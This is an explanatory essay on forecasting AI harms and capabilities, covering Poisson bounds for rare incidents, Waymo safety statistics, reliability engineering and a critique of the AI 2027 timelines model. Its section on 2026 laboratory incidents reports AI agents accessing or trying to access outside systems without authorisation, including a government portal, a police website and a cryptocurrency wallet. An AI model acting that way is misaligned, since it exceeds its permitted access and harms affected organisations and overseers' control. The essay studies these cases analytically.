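The hackathon forecast predicts how many incidents the database will contain if recent growth continues, which is useful to an organisation deciding how many editors it needs. The forecasters acknowledge that it doesn't predict the amount or rate of harm, because it has no separate measure of exposure or reporting. They still recommend that policymakers prioritise the categories with the fastest projected growth, such as malicious use and misinformation. The counts alone can't support that recommendation, since those categories may be growing because journalists have become more interested in them.

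### Which reporting duties supply a denominator?

New laws will produce more incident reports, but most of them don't require companies to disclose how much people use their systems.

| Rule | What companies must report | Published measure of exposure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles | Collisions | Miles driven | In force |
| US federal order on vehicle crashes | Certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | None | In force |
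| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | None | Postponed |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | None | From January 2027 |

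Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected the EU's incident reporting to begin that August. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even when these reporting duties apply, they may add little to the public record. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the EU doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports sent to different authorities. The California and New York laws for frontier AI cover only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure either. They also focus on severe events, which are too rare for their rate to be estimated well from a yearly count.

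The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Companies could use this monitoring to record exposure, but the Act doesn't specify how they should analyse the data. The results would be far more useful if companies measured exposure in a common unit, such as conversations on a given subject for chatbots or AI-assisted decisions for hospitals.

Companies that hold such records could also estimate some harm rates from random samples instead of incident counts. Suppose a chatbot company randomly sampled 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and independent reviewers judged the chatbot's responses harmful in 80 of them. The estimated harm rate would be 8%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Press attention and growth in use would not distort this estimate. The company would still need a reliable way to find the relevant conversations, and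 reviewers would have to apply the same standard each year.

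## What can be inferred from very few severe incidents?

Random sampling works for harms that appear in a few per cent of conversations, but a sample of 1,000 would almost never include a harm that occurs once in a million. For the most serious kinds of failure, a forecaster may have five recorded events, one, or none.

### From no events to five

If the harm rate λ is constant, the Poisson formula gives the probability of no events over an exposure E as e^(−λE). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

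e^(−λE) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / E ≈ 3/E.

A company whose agents have completed ten million tasks without a severe incident can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of such incidents is below about three per ten million tasks. If the agents complete twice as many tasks without a severe incident, this upper bound falls by half.

A Bayesian forecaster would usually describe the unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a, a second parameter b and a mean of a/b. After n events in exposure E, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with mean

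(a + n) / (b + E).

The prior thus has the same effect as observing *a* events in *b* units of earlier exposure. Forecasters who want a prior with little influence set *b* close to zero and usually set *a* to 1 (a flat prior) or 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior). With no events, the posterior means are 1/E and 0.5/E, so the first is twice the second however long the record without events becomes. After five events they are 6/E and 5.5/E, a difference of 9%.

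Five events still leave a wide range for the expected number, with an exact 95% interval of 1.6 to 11.7. If the expected number were 1.6, five or more events would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.7, five or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Changes in the rate are even harder to detect. If a company had five severe incidents one year and ten the next, with the same exposure and no change in the underlying rate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

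### How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the zero-event bound to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than theirs, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

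One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The objection doesn't affect the two main figures, because Kalra and Paddock used an exact formula for the 275 million miles, and the normal distribution is a good approximation for 96 deaths.

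Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The exact interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. Three events are enough to show a reduction because the difference is so large.

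Waymo's injury figures don't settle the question about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The benchmark is also Waymo's own, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, found a rate of injury crashes 81% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million Waymo miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute could calculate this only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies don't have to disclose.

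### Is the rate rising?

A forecaster who suspects that the rate is changing can use a power-law process, in which the rate at time t is

λβt^(β−1).

The expected number of events by time T is then λT^β. The rate is constant if β is 1, rises if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1. For n events at times t₁ to t_n, the log-likelihood is

n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln tᵢ − λT^β.

For any given β, the best λ is n/T^β. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

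β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

Late events have small values of ln(T/tᵢ), so they raise the estimate. Suppose six incidents occur in months 7, 11, 15, 18, 20 and 23 of a two-year record. The logarithms add up to 3.0, so the estimate is 2, which means the rate has risen in proportion to time.

Given the number of events, each β ln(T/tᵢ) behaves like an independent exponential variable with a mean of 1, so 2nβ/β̂ has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With six events, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 4.40 and 23.3. Multiplying both limits by β̂/(2n), which is 2/12 here, gives a 95% interval for β of about 0.73 to 3.9.

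Six events are too few to tell whether the rate is falling slowly, constant or rising steeply. When the rate is constant, the true value is 1, but the estimate is biased upwards, averaging 1.2, and is 2 or more about 8% of the time. If we fit λ to the six events in each case, the model predicts about 2 incidents in the following year at the lower end of the interval and about 23 at the upper end. If the estimate stayed at 2, it would take twelve events for the interval to exclude a constant rate.

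### Clean records of old systems

A clean record may also consist mostly of exposure to systems that people no longer use. If exposure doubles every four months and has done so for a long time, the share of all exposure in the last d months is

1 − 2^(−d/4).

Half of the total comes from the last four months and seven-eighths from the last year. Waymo's mileage has grown more slowly, but more than half of it came in the nine months after September 2025, when the total was 127 million miles (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025).

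Suppose a company's agents have completed 100 million tasks without a severe incident, and their workload doubles every four months. The upper bound on the severe incident rate across all its models is 3 per 100 million tasks. A model that replaced the others a month ago started with no record and has since done only about 16 million of those tasks, so its own upper bound is 19 per 100 million.

The company could apply the lower bound to the new model if the new model were at least as safe as the earlier ones. But those models may have had a clean record because they weren't capable of causing the harm. Years of safe use of chatbots that can only write text provide very little evidence about the safety of agents that can operate other people's computers.

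### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had accessed or tried to access outside systems without authorisation, mostly during tests or training. The table lists six cases with published dates. Five come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and the wallet case comes from Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

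| Outside system | Company | Event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies' systems | Google | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Library and Archives Canada | Possibly OpenAI | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 days from the first attempt |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI | 26 June | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
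| Hugging Face | OpenAI | July | 21 July | 3 weeks or less |
| Philadelphia police website | Anthropic | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |

The events are spread over about ten weeks, but companies, governments and outside researchers disclosed five of the six within a single four-week period. After the Hugging Face incident, companies began to search their old logs. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) and four more a month later. It rated two of those four as critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By the time of this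 second disclosure, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents. The first was in January and the last on 6 October, but most were in May or June.

Fitting the power-law process to the table shows how misleading the disclosure dates are. The fit covers 1 January to 31 October and uses the middle of the month where the table gives only a month.

| Dates used | Estimate of β | 95% interval | Implied rate at the end of October |
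|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 6.4 | 2.4 to 12.5 | 3.9 a month |
| Occurrence | 1.7 | 0.6 to 3.3 | 1.0 a month |

If the forecaster used disclosure dates for the six incidents, they would confidently conclude that incidents were increasing very rapidly, but that trend mostly reflects when companies searched their logs. The dates on which the incidents happened are compatible with a constant rate.

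The second fit isn't reliable either, because the newest incidents are still missing, as they are from the public databases. If exposure doubles every four months and incidents typically take three months to emerge, about 41% of all exposure is too recent for its incidents to have emerged. None of the six cases happened after 18 July. Companies have tightened their controls since then, so there may have been fewer incidents, but a three-month delay would produce the same gap. At least two incidents did happen later: the one on 6 October and a case, described in Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*, in which Anthropic's Claude obtained aggregate voter data from Georgia.

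The total also depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the July events as a single incident, although several models took part. Google's case is one disclosure but involved three companies. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, so a forecaster could count it as one incident, or as none if relying only on company announcements. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports the company's explanation that the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

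Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* suggests counting affected organisations instead. The Poisson interval is 11 to 30 for 19 incidents and 81 to 122 for 100 organisations, so the choice of unit affects the count far more than random variation does. Not all 19 incidents are intrusions; one of the six from September concerned instructions that a model had written in its own notes.

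METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with new models. Anthropic's large share probably has more to do with how much it publishes than with how its models compare with others.

The Poisson model requires incidents to be independent, and these aren't. The startup Irregular, which ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models reached outside systems, said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If five incidents came from two separate mistakes, the forecaster has only two independent events. The 95% interval for the expected number of mistakes then runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range, compared with a 7-fold range for five independent events.

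Anthropic's first review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about 2 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6, if we count each incident as one run and assume the runs were independent. This rate comes from a particular set of cybersecurity tests, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the agents have different tasks and safeguards.

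### What can failure-free operation support?

Reliability engineers had to interpret records with no failures long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that society often requires critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. For example, civil aviation aims for at most about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. By the 3/E rule, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine.

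A record with no failures also supports only modest predictions. With a flat prior, a system that has had no failures over an exposure E has a probability of E/(E + F) of having none over a further exposure F. After a year without failures, the chance of another such year is therefore 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, the same record gives 71%.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that this sensitivity can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions when there are few or no failures. It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only the beliefs they can defend and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

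Suppose an engineer has confidence θ that a fleet's death rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a clean record does least to rule it out. After E failure-free miles, confidence that the rate is below p is

θe^(−εE) / [θe^(−εE) + (1 − θ)e^(−pE)].

Let p be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. The engineer reaches 95% confidence after the following distances:

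| Initial confidence θ | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

High initial confidence can make the required testing feasible, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out. But that confidence must come from other evidence, such as design reviews, simulation or similar systems, and the calculation can't show whether it is justified.

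Even a small doubt about a reliability claim can account for most of the estimated probability of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a single claim of this kind. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure per use is at most 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that the system always fails if the claim is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then about 1%, a thousand times the claimed limit.

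Engineers can also expand use in stages, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping". Suppose they give a 50% probability to the system having no fault that could cause the failure. After a first exposure without the failure, the worst-case probability that a second exposure will also be free of it is 83% if the second is as long as the first, and 97% if it is a tenth as long. Small steps therefore limit the risk while the record grows. If the engineers give no probability to a fault-free system, the worst case offers no guarantee. This seriously limits the method's use for AI agents, since few people would expect them to be free of faults.

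*Safety Case Templates* also requires the tests to be run on the same software version that the claim is about. Later work on conservative inference relaxes this requirement by assuming that a change has probably made the system safer. That assumption is reasonable for a small repair but hard to defend for a new AI model with new abilities. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles correlated tests by allowing each test's outcome to depend on the previous outcome.

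Some critics reject the statistical approach more broadly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. A common objection is that conventional software doesn't fail at random, because it gives the same result for the same inputs and internal state. The randomness comes from the situations it encounters, so a failure rate describes the software in a particular setting and may change when people use it differently. Failure rates are still meaningful, but a clean record in one setting may not apply to another.

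Driverless Future calls RAND's conclusion about driverless cars untenable as stated. Counting miles until a death ignores much other evidence, but Kalra and Paddock said in the RAND report that developers would need methods beyond test-driving. Developers could, for example, infer the rate of severe crashes from the rate of milder ones, which are far more common.

Waymo's figures show the risk of assuming that the same share of incidents will be severe in a new system as in an old one. They imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers. About 5.7% of the human drivers' injury crashes were serious or fatal, so the same share would predict about ten for Waymo. The actual number was about three. The estimate was too high for Waymo, but it could just as easily be too low for another new kind of system, if that system had fewer minor failures and a larger share of severe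 ones.

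## How does weak identification change a forecast?

A parameter that the data barely determine, such as the ceiling of a logistic curve, may hardly affect a forecast for the next few months but dominate one several years ahead. The forecast's standard error shows how quickly the uncertainty grows.

### The cost of one extra parameter

Suppose a forecaster has measured the capability of 25 AI systems, released at even intervals over three years, and each system falls about half a doubling above or below the trend, independently of the others. The forecaster can fit a straight line to the logarithm of capability, which assumes steady exponential growth, or a quadratic, which lets the growth rate rise or fall steadily.

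Let x be the distance from the middle of the record, divided by half the record's length. Then x is 1 at the end of the record and 3 three years later. For n systems with noise σ, the standard error of the fitted trend is approximately

line: (σ/√n) × √(1 + 3x²)

quadratic: (σ/√n) × √(1 + 3x² + (5/4)(3x² − 1)²).

Here σ/√n is 0.5/5, or 0.1 doublings.

| Time after the record ends | Standard error, line (doublings) | Standard error, quadratic (doublings) | 95% range, line | 95% range, quadratic |
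|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | factor of 1.3 either way | factor of 1.5 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 0.53 | 2.95 | 2.1 | 55 |

(These ranges are for the trend. A single new system would also have its own departure from it.)

At the end of the record, the choice between fitting a line and a quadratic hardly matters. Three years later, the quadratic's extra parameter widens the forecast range from a factor of about 2 either way to a factor of 55. The line's error grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the record, whereas the quadratic's grows with the square of that distance.

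The line's narrow range comes from assuming that the growth rate never changes. Suppose the rate instead rises each year by 0.3 doublings a year. Within the record, the best straight line would miss the true curve by at most about 0.2 doublings, and a standard test would detect the bend only about one time in six. Three years after the record ends, the true value would be 2.9 doublings above the line, or more than seven times the line's value. Moss's four curves show the same problem in a real record. They fitted METR's data about equally well and then diverged by years.

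### Why dates are harder to forecast than levels

Forecasters are often asked when AI will reach some threshold. If capability is D doublings below the threshold and grows by g doublings a year, the waiting time is

t = D/g.

The waiting time is D/g, so uncertainty in the growth rate g skews the distribution of dates. Suppose D is 6 and the estimate of g is 2, with a standard error of 0.5, which gives a central estimate of three years. The 95% range for g is about 1.0 to 3.0, so the waiting time ranges from 2.0 to 5.9 years. The textbook formula gives the waiting time a standard error of D × 0.5/g², or 0.75 years, and a symmetric interval from 1.5 to 4.5 years. That interval starts too early and excludes late dates that the data allow.

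A better method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, tests each possible waiting time separately. If t is correct, D − tg should be zero. The 95% confidence set therefore contains every t for which D − tĝ is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, where ĝ is the estimated growth rate and s its standard error. If D is known exactly, this means

(ĝ² − 1.96²s²)t² − 2Dĝt + D² ≤ 0.

When the first bracket is positive, the solution is an ordinary interval, here the 2.0 to 5.9 years found above. If ĝ is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the bracket is negative and the set has no upper end. For example, if s were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the set would run from 1.4 years to never, while the textbook interval would run from half a year ago to 6.5 years from now.

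Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, proved that any valid 95% confidence set for a ratio like D/g must sometimes be unbounded. This is because the ratio can take any value when D and g are both close to zero, and is undefined when g is exactly zero. When both are near zero, the set must be unbounded about 95% of the time. A method that always gives an interval with two finite ends has a true confidence level of zero, meaning that for some true values of the ratio, the interval almost never contains the right answer. Bootstrapping doesn't help if it also produces only finite intervals.

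Weak identification becomes a problem for AI forecasts when the forecaster allows the trend to bend, even though the growth rate of time horizons is many standard errors above zero. If the same 25 systems show an estimated growth rate of three doublings a year and no visible bend, and the threshold is nine doublings above the end of the trend, Fieller's method with a straight line gives a waiting time of 2.7 to 3.4 years. With a quadratic, it gives 1.9 years to never, because the data are consistent with a downward bend sharp enough to keep capability below the threshold permanently. The textbook interval for the same quadratic is 1.1 to 4.9 years.

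When the range of plausible dates for crossing the threshold has no upper limit, a forecaster can still give a range for capability at a fixed date, or a probability that it will have crossed the threshold by then.

More data may not narrow the range of dates. Suppose another year of results reduces the standard error of the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.4, but also lowers the estimate from 2 doublings a year to 1.5. The textbook standard error for the time needed to gain six doublings then rises from 0.75 years to 1.07. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project made a similar point about their own model, telling a reader that they might become less confident about the milestone's date if another year of data made it look further away.

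### Medians, means and modes

Since the distribution is skewed, the most likely date, the median and the mean can be far apart. If the waiting time is log-normal with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms, the most likely waiting time is 2.6 years and the mean is 6.9 years. If there is any chance of never reaching the threshold, the mean is infinite. Forecasters therefore usually report medians.

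In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This forecast is strongly skewed, with about ten times as many years between the 50% and 90% dates as between the 10% and 50% dates.

The scenario's title caused confusion for the same reason. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the events in the scenario. But when they published it in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

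Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the date the AI Futures Project's new model gave with every parameter set to its median. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that these are different statistics, so the gap exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds.

A date calculated from median parameters can also differ from the median date. Suppose a project has two steps, and the time for each is log-normal with a median of one year and a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The project's median time is about 2.4 years, not 2, because a long delay in either step adds more time than a quick finish can save.

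### How the AI 2027 model produced its dates

*AI 2027* came with a timelines model that estimated when companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI system able to do the coding work of an AI company far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and described the model's steps in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025).

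The simpler version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years. The program repeatedly drew most of the uncertain parameters from log-normal distributions and calculated a date from each draw, which gave a distribution of dates. It also added time for the systems to become cheap enough, and shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up research.

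The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to one that shrinks. In the shrinking case, each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is T₀, the time for n doublings is

T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a.

As n grows, this approaches T₀/a, so the horizon becomes infinite at that time. The original model set a at 0.1 in every simulation, which made the horizon infinite 45 months after the start. The table shows how much this choice mattered. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and leaves out the later adjustments for cost and research speed.

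| Reduction in each doubling time | Months until a horizon of 1.5 months | Months until a horizon of 10 years | Months until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Jurkovic and Lifland's thresholds differ 80-fold. With a constant doubling time, using the higher threshold delays the forecast by 28 months, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only 8 months. The assumed acceleration therefore makes a very uncertain threshold look fairly unimportant. It does the same for the initial horizon. When one reader lowered that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

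### What titotal objected to, and what the forecasters conceded

The main objection was that METR's data, which then had only 11 points, didn't support this particular curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, that matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

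The critique also questioned how the model handled AI's effect on research. The model applied a speed-up from AI to every simulation, so even the "exponential" case accelerated. When titotal ran the equation backwards from 2025, it implied that progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

A second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, began with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. In their write-up, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the scores, with a ceiling they had chosen. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had already almost reached it. The simulations used dates that the forecasters had estimated separately, rather than their fitted curve.

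Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the discussion of the critique. They agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's typical path, withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration, promised to correct the write-up, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland also accepted that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

They argued that a model should include important influences even when there are no data on them. Their main argument for acceleration was conceptual: going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible, and thought the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be above 10% without any built-in acceleration. They also defended their choice of ceiling for RE-Bench, because the curve fitted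 to the data levelled off at about 0.5, although known solutions already scored 1.0.

Using knowledge from outside the data to set the ceiling was right, because it is a better guide than an early logistic fit. But the resulting date then comes largely from that outside knowledge, and readers who saw a fitted curve could easily have thought it came from the scores.

By then Lifland had updated the model, treating the size of the reduction as uncertain and often delaying the start of the acceleration. The update's two versions had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

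### What moved the medians

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The new model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) this requires. It then projects how quickly a leading company will reach that level, allowing for growth in chips and staff, diminishing returns to research, and help from AI. The group acknowledges that it based only some of the parameters on data and guessed the rest by intuition.

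With Lifland's median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project gives an approximate breakdown of these five years:

| Change | Delay | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year | 0.6 years from 80% horizons growing more slowly than predicted, the rest mostly revised judgements |
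| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Diminishing returns that the old model had left out, a programming error and a less optimistic method of interpolation |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Compute needed for experiments | 1 year | An input that the old model had left out |

Only 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the total, clearly comes from new capability data. The breakdown is rough, since the size of each contribution in a non-linear model can depend on the order in which the forecaster makes the changes. But the group also concluded that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

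The forecasters' own medians include adjustments for things the model leaves out, and they moved by less than the model did.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
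| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |

(AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. The first reason it lists is a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which is partly a change of measurement. The switch reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In a plain exponential forecast, that reduction alone would make a date four years away about ten months earlier. The AI Futures Model isn't a plain extrapolation, so this is only a guide to how much the switch mattered.

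In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates, but the question and the method had both changed. The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they no longer allow for a government slowing it down. The model also gained two alternatives to time horizons, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

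The forecasters prefer uplift. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the current uplift, U_AC the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d the doubling time, the waiting time is

d × log₂[(U_AC − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a forecast of 21 months, or roughly May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the full model's central value, adds about four months, whereas the 80-fold disagreement about the right time horizon changed the forecast by 28 months under steady growth.

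The other two parameters are much less certain. A current uplift of 1.2, the upper end of a METR study's results, would give a wait of 33 months, while the fourfold uplift in an Anthropic staff survey would give 13. The doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 because Anthropic's latest model was above its long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it again to 5, partly out of deference to colleagues. The waiting time is proportional to the doubling time, so the forecast date now depends largely on two surveys and a series of judgements. Uplift gives the forecast a clearer endpoint than time horizons do, but its record is much shorter.

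Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, which makes the agreement more meaningful. But all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, and the same people chose the parameters for each. The update mentions that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

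### How far does the critique hold?

Later evidence has supported the main objection. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that replacing only the accelerating trend with an exponential one would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen in recent systems, about four months, the exponential trend gave 2030. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder and because disagreement about acceleration could lead to vastly different predictions.

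The critique was probably most useful on AI's effect on research. Lifland and Kokotajlo hadn't studied that part closely when they replied, and said the assumed speed-up seemed reasonable. Six months later, their corrections to this part of the model accounted for two of the five years by which the forecast date moved. Much uncertainty remains, because the available records barely constrain how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

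The critique is less convincing where it favours simpler curves. According to titotal, METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to 11 points. That is good advice for describing the record, but a forecast that extends the exponential still assumes that the growth rate won't change. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. A close match wouldn't have narrowed the forecast much, because curves that fit the past similarly well can still predict dates for a superhuman coder that are years apart.

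## What do Bayesian methods add when the data say little?

When the record isn't enough to choose between forecasts, forecasters rely on judgement, and Bayesian methods let them do so formally. The calculation returns a posterior for every parameter, even those that no amount of data could determine, so it is hard to tell how much of the posterior came from the data.

### How a prior divides what the data can't

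Incident counts provide a simple example. Suppose a forecaster knows exposure exactly and divides the counts by it. What remains is the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability. In logarithms, the yearly growth rates of the two add up:

s = a + b,

where a is the growth rate of the harm rate and b that of the reporting probability. Unlimited data would determine s, but not a or b.

Let the priors for a and b be independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_a and σ_b. Once the forecaster knows s, the posterior for a is also normal, with

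mean = s × σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_b²)

variance = σ_a²σ_b² / (σ_a² + σ_b²).

The table uses s = 0.6, which means that counts per unit of exposure grow by 82% a year.

| Prior standard deviations of a and b | Posterior mean of a | Posterior standard deviation of a | Estimated growth of the harm rate | Probability that harm is rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | s/2 | 0.71 | 35% a year | 66% |
| 1 and 3 | s/10 | 0.95 | 6% a year | 53% |

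Both rows use the same unlimited data. Each answer is well defined, but the prior determined how s was split, with the larger share going to the rate the forecaster was less sure about.

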